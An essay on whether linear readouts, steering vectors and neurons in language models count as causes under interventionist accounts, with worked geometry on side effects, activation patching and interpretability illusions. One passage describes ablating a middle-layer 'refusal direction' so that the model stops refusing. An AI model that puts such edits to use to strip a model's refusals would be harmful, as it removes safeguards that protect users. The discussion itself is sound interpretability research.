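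They respond by letting P determine only the probabilities of M's values. In their example, M is a decision-like variable with two values, m₁ and m₂, and P is a brain state with four. The probability of m₁ is .75, .5, .25 or 0, depending on the brain state. An intervention could then switch M from m₁ to m₂ while the brain state stays the same, which the exclusion argument says cannot happen. They accept that if M could affect a physical outcome in this way, physical causes would not be sufficient for everything physical.

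This idea may or may not work for minds, but it doesn't help with readouts, because once the activation vector h is given, v·h has one value with probability 1.

But readouts may not need defending against Baumgartner's rejoinder, which is aimed at properties that do *not* reduce to their bases, as many philosophers believe of mental states. He grants that total cholesterol is just the sum of HDL and LDL, so that whatever it causes, it causes because they do, and they cannot confound a test of it. The same goes for a readout, which is just a weighted sum of neurons. If a network's later layers respond only to the readout v·h, there is no further question of whether the readout or the neurons are the real cause of the behaviour.

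This concession doesn't make every readout a cause. Total cholesterol is also just a sum, and in the first cholesterol example the risk at Medium was either .1 or .8. Experiments can detect this kind of failure. A researcher can test realization-independence by holding v·h fixed and changing h, which takes a few lines of code. Baumgartner's impossible experiment would instead change v·h while holding h fixed.

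### What the strict view would rule out

If the original definition applied to every supervening quantity, including those that reduce to their bases, a stove's temperature would not cause burns. The temperature supervenes on the motion of the stove's molecules, and that motion damages the skin of anyone who touches the stove.

Baumgartner would avoid this result by treating temperature as reducible. Weslake raises a more general objection against anyone who makes no such exception. For any variable, we can define others that are logically or conceptually related to it. If we had to hold all of those fixed as well, no variable could be a cause.

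Single neurons illustrate this well. Write r for v·h and s for w·h in the two-dimensional example. The neurons are then

h₁ = 0.6r + 0.8s and h₂ = 0.8r − 0.6s.

With r = 2 and s = 1, this gives back (2, 1). So h₁ is a weighted sum of readouts, just as r is a weighted sum of neurons, and it cannot change unless r or s does. If this kind of dependence disqualifies r as a cause, it also disqualifies h₁.

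The computer actually stores the neurons' values, while the readouts exist only in our description. This difference can matter where a network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. But the strict view still fails, because its reasoning also applies to neurons. The computer stores a neuron's value as a pattern of electric charge in memory, and the value cannot change unless the charge does. The charge would therefore replace the neuron as the cause, and the particles that make up the charge would in turn replace the charge. Weslake mentions the related worry that if physics has no lowest level, causation would "drain away" altogether.

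So the strict view gives no special reason to distrust directions. Anyone who accepts neurons as causes has to accept that readouts can be causes too. But as Weslake notes, a higher-level property is not a cause simply because its base is one, and showing that it meets the conditions takes substantive work.

### Parts of a process and earlier causes

The relation between a process and its parts raises a different problem. Rhodopsin is a light-sensitive molecule in the eye, and its change of shape is one stage in turning light into a nerve signal. Bechtel and Craver argue that the change of shape therefore cannot *cause* that process, and Woodward agrees. The change of shape can still cause later stages of the process.

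The same distinction applies to ablation. Suppose researchers ablate a component in a middle layer, and the model stops making its verbs agree with its nouns. The component's activity comes before the verb and is distinct from it, so it may well be a cause of the verb. But if the researchers describe the effect as "the model's computation of agreement", the component's activity is one step in that computation rather than an earlier cause of it.

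Researchers often want to know which components belong to a process. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* sets out Carl Craver's two conditions for something to be a working part of a mechanism. The component must be a part of the mechanism, and the two must be *mutually manipulable*, meaning that an ideal intervention on what the component does can change what the mechanism does, and vice versa. In the grammar example, ablation tests the first direction. To test the other, a researcher can supply prompts that require agreement and check whether the component's activity changes.

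The *Note* also reports Baumgartner and Casini's 2017 objection that such interventions are impossible, because a part and its whole cannot change independently, as an ideal intervention requires. This repeats the exclusion argument. Felipe Romero argued in 2015 that experiments of this kind are fat-handed interventions. For example, changing the prompt changes the computation of agreement only by changing the components that carry it out.

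In 2016, Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter proposed using this defect as evidence. If experimenters keep looking for a way to change a process without also changing a certain component, and always fail, the best explanation may be that the component is part of the process. The inference is stronger when the search is more thorough, and interpretability researchers can search more thoroughly than most experimenters because they can set any component to any value.

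Mutual manipulability can also hold between a cause and its effect. Woodward points out that it seems to hold in feedback loops generally, and between a nerve cell's voltage and its ion channels, whose relation he takes to be causal. A language model writing a long text is in such a loop, because it takes its own earlier words as input when it produces the next one. Suppose that raising the readout for positive sentiment leads to more cheerful words, and that cheerful words in the text raise the readout at later positions. A researcher could then change the words by raising the readout, or raise the readout by typing cheerful words into the text. The readout and the words affect each other over time, but neither is part of the other.

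### When a feature is too close to the behaviour

A cause also has to be distinct from its effect. Woodward's test for this is independent fixability, which rules out a causal relation between saying "hello" and saying "hello" loudly. A "refusal" feature may not seem distinct from its effect, because its name mentions the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

Philosophers once argued on similar grounds that desires cannot cause actions, since the desire to drink beer, for example, seems logically connected to drinking beer. Woodward thinks the argument fails because every combination of desire and action is possible. People can want beer without drinking it, and can drink it out of politeness without wanting it. This last combination would be impossible if we insisted that anyone who drinks beer must, by definition, want it.

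The name "refusal feature" is harmless for the same reason. Suppose researchers find a direction in a middle layer that stops refusals when ablated, and call it the refusal direction. They can still specify it as a list of numbers and measure its readout before the model has written anything. They can also fix the readout and the refusal independently, by setting the readout high and overwriting a later layer so that the model complies, or by setting it low and making the model refuse. But if they defined the feature as present whenever the model refused, whatever the model's activations, they would have no separate cause to test.

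The last layer is different because the model computes a score for each possible next token directly from it, as a weighted sum of the final activation vector (leaving aside a rescaling step). If v points along the weights for "Sorry", a word that often begins a refusal, then the readout in that layer is the score for "Sorry", up to a constant factor. Steering along v therefore makes "Sorry" more likely by changing the score itself, rather than by changing something that causes the score.

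With the same v in a middle layer, the case is less clear-cut. Each later layer adds an update to the activation vector, so at any one position

final readout = middle-layer readout + v·(sum of the later updates).

A researcher can fix the middle-layer and final readouts independently, since she can set the later updates to anything she likes. The middle-layer readout therefore passes Woodward's test and can be a cause of the score. But if she adds α to it, she also adds α to the final readout by simple arithmetic, unless the later layers counteract it. The model would say "Sorry" more often even if no later layer responded to the change. The causal claim would be true but not very interesting, because she has only added to the output at an earlier layer. To find out whether the model uses the readout in its own processing, she would have to check whether the later updates change.

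A "sentiment" readout usually has less of this problem, since the sentiment of the prompt is clearly different from the sentiment of the reply. But a researcher who measures the readout on words the model has already written may be measuring an effect of those words.

What a state represents may depend on things outside the system, which leaves one more gap between a readout and the property it represents. Weslake notes that most of the theories that lead philosophers to distinguish mental from physical states have this consequence. On these theories, a brain state alone does not settle what someone is thinking, and the exclusion argument returns in another form. If we hold the brain state fixed and change only the surroundings, the content of the thought may change, but the person's movement will not. An interventionist can answer that if we hold the surroundings fixed, we can change the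 content only by changing the brain state, and then the movement may change too. For an interventionist, one suitable model is enough to make the content a cause. Weslake accepts that this answer is available but thinks it exposes a weakness in interventionism.

Suppose two identical copies of a network serve different users. In the first copy, nearly all the requests that raise a certain readout are toxic. In the second, nearly all are harmless requests that mention a particular demographic group. On some theories of representation, the readout represents toxicity in the first copy and the demographic group in the second. Yet if both copies hold the same activation vectors, every edit will have the same effect on both. A researcher could not use steering or ablation to determine which label was right for a given copy, and would have to look at the requests.

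## What setting one direction does to an activation vector

Whatever a readout represents, researchers can change it only by changing the activation vector. Because that vector has thousands of entries, both of the problems that arose with diets and cholesterol can occur here too. Geometry determines how much scope there is for them, and researchers can calculate this before running any experiment.

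### One number fixed, thousands free

Setting the readout v·h to 3 puts one equation on the d components of h, which leaves d − 1 dimensions free. With v = (0.6, 0.8), the solutions form a line through (2.6, 1.8) and (5, 0). In a model with d = 4,096, they form a space of 4,095 dimensions.

Any particular edit picks out one of these vectors. Steering, directional ablation and *clamping*, which holds the readout at a chosen value c on every input, all replace h with h + αv. They differ only in α, which the researcher chooses in steering, and which equals −v·h in ablation and c − v·h in clamping. Each edit moves h only along v, so everything perpendicular to v stays the same, and the result is the nearest vector to h that has the new readout.

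As in the trials of cholesterol drugs, only the conclusion is ambiguous. "Setting the readout to 3 makes the model refuse" is a claim about every vector with that readout, but the researcher has tested only one such vector per prompt.

Researchers with a sparse autoencoder often clamp a latent instead of a readout. If they change the latent a₁ to c and leave the rest of h alone, they add (c − a₁)v₁. But some rebuild the whole vector from the edited latents, as Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) do in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, which compares methods for editing features. The new vector then lacks whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so it differs from h even when no latent is edited. The fair baseline is therefore a run on the unedited reconstruction. Bhalla and colleagues also set the latent to a multiple of the largest latent active at that point, rather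 than to a constant, because the same constant can have drastically different effects on different tokens and prompts.

### Three directions in a plane

An edit along v also moves other readouts. If u is another direction of length 1, then

u·(h + αv) = u·h + α(u·v),

where u·v is the cosine of the angle between them. Only directions perpendicular to v keep their readouts. Take three directions in a plane, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees:

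v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0.5, 0.866), v₃ = (−0.5, 0.866).

Here v₂ = v₁ + v₃, so the readouts r₁, r₂ and r₃ satisfy r₂ = r₁ + r₃ for any h. Three edits that each raise r₁ by 1 have different effects on r₂ and r₃.

| Added to h | Change in r₁ | Change in r₂ | Change in r₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| (1, 0.577) | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| (1, −0.577) | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Adding (1, 0) is ordinary steering. A researcher who knows that r₃ affects the output and r₂ doesn't can instead add (1, 0.577), which leaves r₃ unchanged. Because r₁ = r₂ − r₃, no edit can raise r₁ without changing r₂ or r₃. If both affect the output by routes of their own, every intervention on r₁ is fat-handed, meaning that it also acts on the output through r₂ or r₃.

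A second diet with a different ratio of vitamins to calories separated the two effects, but a further edit can't do the same here. Suppose one unit of r₁, r₂ or r₃ changes the output by b₁, b₂ or b₃. The three edits then change the output by b₁ + 0.5b₂ − 0.5b₃, b₁ + b₂ and b₁ − b₃. The first of these, the effect of (1, 0), is the average of the other two, so there are only two independent equations for three unknowns, and no further edit in the plane adds a third. Because r₁ = r₂ − r₃, a network that responds only to r₁ gives the same results in every experiment as one that responds to r₂ − r₃. As long as the response is linear, "r₁ is the cause" is one of several equivalent descriptions. Only a nonlinear response, such as a threshold on r₁, could give a reason to prefer one of them.

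Woodward's revised definition lets an intervention change quantities that are related to its target by definition, as total cholesterol is related to its parts. The equation r₂ = r₁ + r₃ has the same form, but it can also be written as r₁ = r₂ − r₃, so the geometry doesn't determine which readout is the total and which are the parts. If the exemption covered all three readouts, adding (1, 0) would count as an intervention on each, and a researcher could credit the result to any of them.

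### More readouts than dimensions

The same thing happens in any space with more readouts than dimensions. A researcher can set d readouts independently if none of their directions is a weighted sum of the others, but doing so fixes h and therefore every other readout. If a network has m features and m is larger than d, at least m − d of the readouts are determined by the rest. So under superposition, if the features are linear readouts, the full set fails Woodward's condition of independent fixability.

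Smaller sets of readouts can still pass, as any two of the three do in the plane. Someone who studies only refusal and sentiment may well be able to give each readout any value she likes, while both edits also change thousands of readouts she isn't tracking.

We can estimate how much they move if we assume that the directions are random. The squared entries of a unit vector add up to 1, and in a random vector no entry is special, so each square averages 1/d. The same goes for the component along any fixed direction v, so (u·v)² averages 1/d as well. Steering by α shifts the readout along u by α(u·v), and over m random directions the squares of these shifts add up to an average of

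α²m/d.

With α = 10, d = 4,096 and m = 100,000, a typical shift is 10/64, or about 0.16, and the largest is around 0.7. But the shifts have a combined length of √2,441, or about 49, nearly five times the change the researcher wanted. The best edit that still raises the target by 10 reduces this only to about 48, because with so many directions, an edit that shifts some of them less shifts others more.

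Features in a real network are not random directions. Training might push apart features that often occur together, which would make the estimate too high for those features. Or features with related meanings might lie close together, and then steering "refusal" could move "harm" by far more than 0.16.

### Small shifts and thresholds

A defender of steering can accept all this and still argue that most of the shifts have no effect. Later layers may respond to a feature only when its readout passes some threshold. A shift of 0.16 would then have no effect when a feature is well below its threshold, as nearly all features may be on any one input.

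If each of the three features counts as on when its readout is above 0.6, all three are off at h = (0, 0). Adding the first feature's direction, v₁, gives readouts of 1, 0.5 and −0.5. Only the first feature turns on, because the side effects on the other two leave their readouts below the threshold.

When h = v₃, only the third feature is on. Adding v₁ gives v₂, with readouts of 0.5, 1 and 0.5. This turns the third feature off and the second on, but the first, which the researcher was trying to turn on, stays off.

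A network whose inputs never contain the first and third features together could use this arrangement without making mistakes. Something similar may happen in real models. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) recall an earlier finding that many of the weights linking pairs of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. The researchers had suggested that such weights were interference, a by-product of representing many features in few dimensions. If so, the interference is harmless on ordinary inputs, but steering can activate a feature in a context where it would never have occurred.

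To show that the reply holds for a particular edit, a researcher would need to know how close the other readouts are, on her prompts, to the point where later layers start to respond, and compare these margins with the shifts α(u·v). To find which directions to check, she might use a method from Ferreira da Silva and Stefan Heimersheim, who perturb activations along candidate directions and report that the results appear to distinguish feature directions from others. She would also have to test the shifts together, since a later layer could add up thousands of changes that have no effect individually.

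She can test this most directly with several edits that have the same effect on v·h but different side effects, like the three in the table. If the output is nearly the same each time, the side effects don't matter much, at least for the edits she tried. Any two such edits differ only in directions perpendicular to v, so this also tests realization-independence. The result applies only to the α she used. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one direction that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different lengths.

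### Reading a feature and adding it

So far we have used one direction v both to measure the feature and to change it, but researchers often need two. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) applies the common terms to a relative of the sparse autoencoder, calling the encoder's weights for a feature its *read direction* and the decoder's weights its *write direction*.

Suppose a network adds feature A to the activation vector along (1, 0), in amount a, and feature B along (−0.5, 0.866), in amount b:

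h = a(1, 0) + b(−0.5, 0.866).

The readout along (1, 0) is a − 0.5b, which mixes the two features. To recover a, a researcher needs weights that give 1 for A's write direction and 0 for B's. The weights r = (1, 0.577) do this, since r·(1, 0) = 1 and r·(−0.5, 0.866) = 0. The vector r is longer than 1 so that r·h equals exactly a. A good enough probe for A will find r.

If she steers along r by adding (1, 0.577), she raises a by 1.33 but also raises b by 0.67, even though her probe was perfect. To change A alone, she has to add (1, 0). In the table above, adding (1, 0.577) left r₃ unchanged, and v₃ is B's write direction. So an edit can change how much of a feature is in the vector without changing the readout along that feature's write direction.

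This may be one reason why accurate probes can be bad for steering. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tan and others as a case where a probe was highly accurate but steering along its direction did not reliably change behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues discuss a "predict/control discrepancy", a term from Wattenberg and Viégas, in which the features that best predict behaviour are not those that best steer it. Other possible reasons are that the later layers might not use the property at all, or that the probe might have learned a spurious correlate.

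Bhalla and colleagues treat editing as encoding h into features, changing one, and decoding the result into a new vector. One of their encoders is the logit lens, which applies the model's own weights for scoring tokens to an earlier layer. It provides only read directions, so they compute write directions with a pseudoinverse, the closest substitute when a matrix has no inverse. With two features in the plane, an exact inverse exists and gives the write directions (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.866). With more features than dimensions, linear read directions cannot all give 1 for their own feature and 0 for every other, for the same reason that the readouts cannot be set independently. A sparse autoencoder therefore needs its nonlinear encoder to separate the features.

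In the formula for side effects, α(u·v), v is the direction the researcher adds, and u should be the direction a later layer reads from. Comparing two write directions, such as two entries in an autoencoder's dictionary, shows how much the features overlap but not how much editing one will disturb the other.

### Which edit is smallest

Steering along v is the smallest change that produces the desired readout under some measures of length but not others, so its size alone doesn't make it the natural choice.

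Suppose the researcher wants to raise r·h by 1 in the example with features A and B. The smallest edit by ordinary length is (0.75, 0.433), which has length 0.87 and raises a by 1 and b by 0.5. If we instead measure an edit by the amounts of A and B it adds, as √((Δa)² + (Δb)²), the smallest edit is (1, 0), which raises a by 1 and leaves b unchanged.

A rule for measuring lengths and angles is called an *inner product*. If a symmetric matrix G defines the squared length of an edit δ as δᵀGδ, the smallest edit that raises r·h by 1 is

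δ = G⁻¹r / (rᵀG⁻¹r).

For ordinary Euclidean length, G is the identity matrix and the edit points along r. With a different G, the edit can point in another direction.

At the last layer, the model's behaviour gives no reason to prefer ordinary length over other measures of length. Each token's score is a weighted sum of the entries of the final activation vector. If we stretch all the activation vectors along one direction and shrink the tokens' weights along it by the same factor, every score stays the same (again leaving aside the rescaling step), but the angles between activation vectors change, as do the angles between the tokens' weight vectors.

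Park and colleagues proposed a *causal inner product* for this layer in 2024, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) restates their definitions. A concept such as gender has two directions. One is among the weights for tokens, where "queen" differs from "king" along it, and is used to measure the concept. The other is among the activation vectors, where one context differs from another along it, and is used to change the concept. The causal inner product makes the measuring directions of two concepts perpendicular whenever the concepts are causally separable, which means roughly that either can vary without the other, as gender and language can. It also supplies the matrix that turns a measuring direction into a steering direction, as G⁻¹ does above.

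This replaces an arbitrary notion of "smallest" with one based on which concepts can vary separately. The evidence for it is limited, though. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the theory covers only the last layer, while researchers usually steer in the middle ones. In experiments on LLaMA2 7B, Park and colleagues found linear directions for gender, translation and country–capital pairs, among others, but not for part–whole pairs. They also found that separable concepts had nearly perpendicular directions. Lee and colleagues note that later work weakened this result, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine between two of them is about 1/64.

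A d-dimensional activation space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, whichever inner product defines the angles.

### Are single neurons better variables?

Interpretability researchers use "neuron" both for an entry of h and for a hidden unit of an MLP, the small network in each transformer layer that processes one token position at a time. Each hidden unit computes a single number, its activation a, from h. The MLP multiplies a by a fixed vector w, the neuron's output vector, and adds aw to h. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore describe this kind of neuron as a "context-gated steering vector".

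These neurons avoid the main problem with readouts because a researcher can set any one of them without changing the others in its layer, even though Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 of them per layer and d = 4,096. Raising a neuron's activation by t changes h by tw and shifts the readout along every direction u by t(u·w). These shifts happen only because the neuron's activation changed, so they lie on the path from the neuron to the output, and M2 and M4 permit them. The same shifts occur when an ordinary input raises the neuron's activation by t.

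Many neurons respond to unrelated things, and this old objection to them still needs an answer. Anthropic (2023) cited the standard example, a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread this evidence. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Apparently unrelated jobs often have a common origin. For example, one neuron detected "iy" early in training, then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation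 can be and still count. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also responds weakly to stories of other voyages.

The meaning of an intervention on a neuron may therefore depend on the value the experimenter chooses. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study on another Qwen model, found that neurons have most of their influence when strongly active, and that descriptions of them are also more precise at those activations. The model in that study sends each token to a few of many MLPs, called experts. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. So setting the *Titanic* neuron to a high value probably has a fairly definite meaning, much more so than setting it slightly above zero. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

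In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap study what neurons add to h instead of what activates them. They report that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Ablating it removes a push towards "John" on either prompt. A researcher who had seen only the Gospel prompts might call it a Bible neuron, and would then not expect the ablation to affect the password cracker prompt.

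The output vectors were put into words using the Jacobian lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that this lens averages the effects of small changes over many token positions, some of which contribute very noisy values. The 1% figure is therefore for what neurons add when their effects are averaged and treated as linear. A large edit on one prompt could have other consequences.

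In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the vectors that pass between layers but not in the MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much noise. If that is right, a researcher can avoid many of the geometric complications described above by intervening on a neuron instead of a direction in h.

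But one neuron rarely controls much. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to stop its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These counts don't measure how many neurons a particular behaviour needs, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing a model's computations as sparse autoencoder features.

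A researcher who wants to change a whole behaviour will usually have to set many neurons together, and must decide how far to move each one. If they are all in the same layer, the MLP adds up their output vectors, so the edit changes h by

t₁w₁ + t₂w₂ + t₃w₃ + …

The later layers receive only this sum. Steering along a single direction could have produced the same h, and so could many other combinations of neuron changes. In Llama-3.1-8B, changes to one layer's 14,336 neurons can alter the sum in at most 4,096 dimensions, so at least 10,240 dimensions of neuron change have no effect on h.

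## What the later layers do with an altered vector

A researcher who edits h always gets an output, even if no real input would produce the edited vector, and she usually takes the result as evidence about how the model works on ordinary inputs. This inference is sound only if the later layers process the edited vector as they process vectors from the *natural distribution*, the ones the network produces on ordinary inputs without intervention. Otherwise, the model may give the expected answer through a computation it doesn't normally use. Editing a real cause can also seem to have no effect, because other parts of the network compensate for the edit.

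### How edits leave the natural distribution

Activation patching can also produce vectors outside the natural distribution, even though it only uses values from real runs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose the natural vectors for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, one input gives the vector (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). If we patch the first coordinate of the first vector into the second, we get (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc.

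Their general theorem implies that the only convex regions without this problem are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. In such a box, each coordinate can take any value in its range regardless of the others. This condition is stricter than Woodward's independent fixability, which requires only that a combination be logically and mathematically possible. A combination can meet Woodward's condition even if the later layers have never received it.

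Grant and colleagues also measured how far three methods of editing vectors depart from the natural distribution in real language models. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activation vectors of two classes. Sparse autoencoders replace h with a reconstruction. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find directions whose patching produces a chosen output. For each method, they computed the *earth mover's distance* between edited and natural vectors, which is roughly the average distance the vectors in one set would have to move to turn it into the other. This distance was always larger than the distance between two sets of natural vectors. They don't conclude that the methods are invalid, because some departures from the natural distribution make no difference.

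### Harmless and pernicious departures

If the next layer multiplies h by a matrix W, then adding a vector δ with Wδ = 0 changes nothing, however unusual the new vector is. Even when Wδ is not zero, the later layers can still produce the same output. For example, if they respond only to whether a readout is positive or negative, changing the readout from 3 to 0.5 would not affect the model's behaviour, even though the patch might create a combination of values that never occurs naturally.

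Whether a departure is harmless also depends on the claim being made. In a conference talk, Grant and colleagues distinguish finding *a* pathway that does X from finding *the* pathway. An unnatural edit can establish that a pathway exists, but it is much weaker evidence that the model uses that pathway on ordinary inputs.

They call a departure *pernicious* if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a computation that ordinary inputs do not trigger but an intervention can. Their example is a small network in which h has four entries and feeds three units:

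- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network outputs A if the sum of the units is positive. Each class has two natural vectors, and the mean difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Vector | h | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, input 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
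| A, input 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, input 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, input 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, input 1, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, input 2, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit turns both B inputs into A, so a researcher would count it as a complete success. On B's input 2 it works through unit 1, which the network uses for A, but on B's input 1 it works through unit 3, which is zero for every natural vector. The sums after the edit exactly match those of the natural A inputs, so the researcher could not detect the problem from the output.

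As a check, Grant and colleagues move the edited vector to the nearest mixture of natural A vectors. The answer A then disappears, which they take to confirm that the edit worked only because it was unnatural. I think this check is too strict, because it also rejects the edit that worked through unit 1. For both B inputs, the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which no input produces and for which all three units are zero.

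A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, whose score depends on unit 3 and a number supplied by the context. When that number is 0.9, no natural vector leads to C, but the edited vector for B's input 1 does. A researcher who tested only contexts with a lower number would see answer A every time.

One remedy is to penalise unnatural vectors during the search for a direction. The *counterfactual-latent loss* averages natural vectors that already have the values the edit should produce, and penalises the edited vector for its distance from that average. Grant and colleagues found that a small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance in a 7-billion-parameter language model without reducing the success rate. In a small network trained on artificial data, a version of the penalty used on its own cut the distance along the relevant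 dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, and interventions succeeded more than 99% of the time with or without it. This version also helped when they found a direction on one group of classes and tested it on another.

The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful departures. Grant and colleagues say that it makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out, and that they have no general way to tell which departures are harmful.

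### A direction made of two useless ones

A search for directions can also run into trouble when neither part of the direction it finds would work alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃.

Here h₁ tracks the input x but does not affect the output. The output does depend on h₂, which is called *dormant* because it is zero on every input. Only h₃ carries x through to the output.

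Suppose the current input is 1 and we patch from a run on the input 5. The direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) combines the entry that the output ignores with the dormant one. Its readout is 1/√2 in the current run and 5/√2 in the run on 5, so the patch adds 4/√2 times v, which is (2, 2, 0).

| Patch from input 5 into input 1 | New h | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Along h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
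| Along h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Along h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Along v | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along v works as well as patching along h₃. The readout along v varies with the input because of h₁, and the patch turns that variation into a change in h₂, which affects the output. Someone who saw only the last row might conclude that the network passes x along v.

Distance from the natural distribution would not help her identify the misleading edit, because that edit is the closer of the two. Natural vectors have the form (t, 0, t). The misleading edit, (3, 2, 1), is √6, or about 2.4, from the nearest of these, while (1, 0, 5) is √8, or about 2.8, away.

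Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They used sentences that first mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then end with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next word is the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that part of the network sends later layers information about whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this. That MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so changes to the neurons' activations along at least 2,304 dimensions do not affect its output.

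Distributed alignment search found one direction among the MLP's neurons and another in the activation vector after layer 8. Each patch's effect is the percentage by which it reduced the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one. At 100% the preference is gone, and above that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| Patch | MLP neurons | Activation vector after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
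| The direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later computations read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

Makelov and colleagues' three results are similar in the activation vector between layers but differ in the MLP. In the MLP, most of the effect disappears if they remove the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, although that part can't affect anything by itself. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the correct answer. They call the MLP result an interpretability illusion and recommend searching in the activation vectors between layers, since everything computed earlier at that position has to pass through those vectors.

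The same pattern appeared for facts in a larger GPT-2 model. A patch along one direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but removing the part of that direction that the output weights ignore eliminated the effect. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing a layer that doesn't seem to store it. An edit needs only some route to the output, so its success is weak evidence of where the model normally stores the fact.

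### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these effects as real facts about representations spread over many neurons, and argue that the test for an illusion also rejects good directions.

Wu and colleagues apply the test to h₃, which both sides accept as the right direction in the copying network. The part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), that the output weights act on is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They report that patching along this part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, so the patch loses 80% of its effect and h₃ looks illusory.

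However, this calculation uses (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its reduced length of about 0.45. If we rescale it to length 1, as patching along a direction requires, the output is 5 and h₃ passes, but so does v. The network has only one output number, so its output depends on only one direction, and the relevant parts of h₃ and v both point along it. This network therefore can't show whether the test works in a real model.

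Wu and colleagues' objections to the GPT-2 experiments are stronger. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, while the unedited model gets 91.6% right, so they would say that the search found nothing. They also point out that a large percentage reduction in the model's preference can be trivial. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, noting that several components usually contribute to one signal, so three with effects of this size would be enough to change the answer.

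Each search in the experiment on facts used a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues say that a search could therefore succeed by finding any direction that produces the one desired answer, and they would want to see the direction work on facts it had not been trained on.

There is also a way to describe the copying network on which v is no illusion. Write r = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 for the readout along v, and s = (h₁ − h₂)/√2. Then

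output = √2·r − √2·s + h₃.

On ordinary inputs h₂ is zero, so r equals s and their effects cancel exactly. Under Woodward's definition, r is still a cause of the output, because changing r while holding s and h₃ fixed changes the output.

Makelov and colleagues accept that the copying network allows this description, but doubt that it fits GPT-2. Their argument implies that nearly every MLP between two communicating components will contain such a direction, and they find it implausible that all these MLPs take part in the task. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

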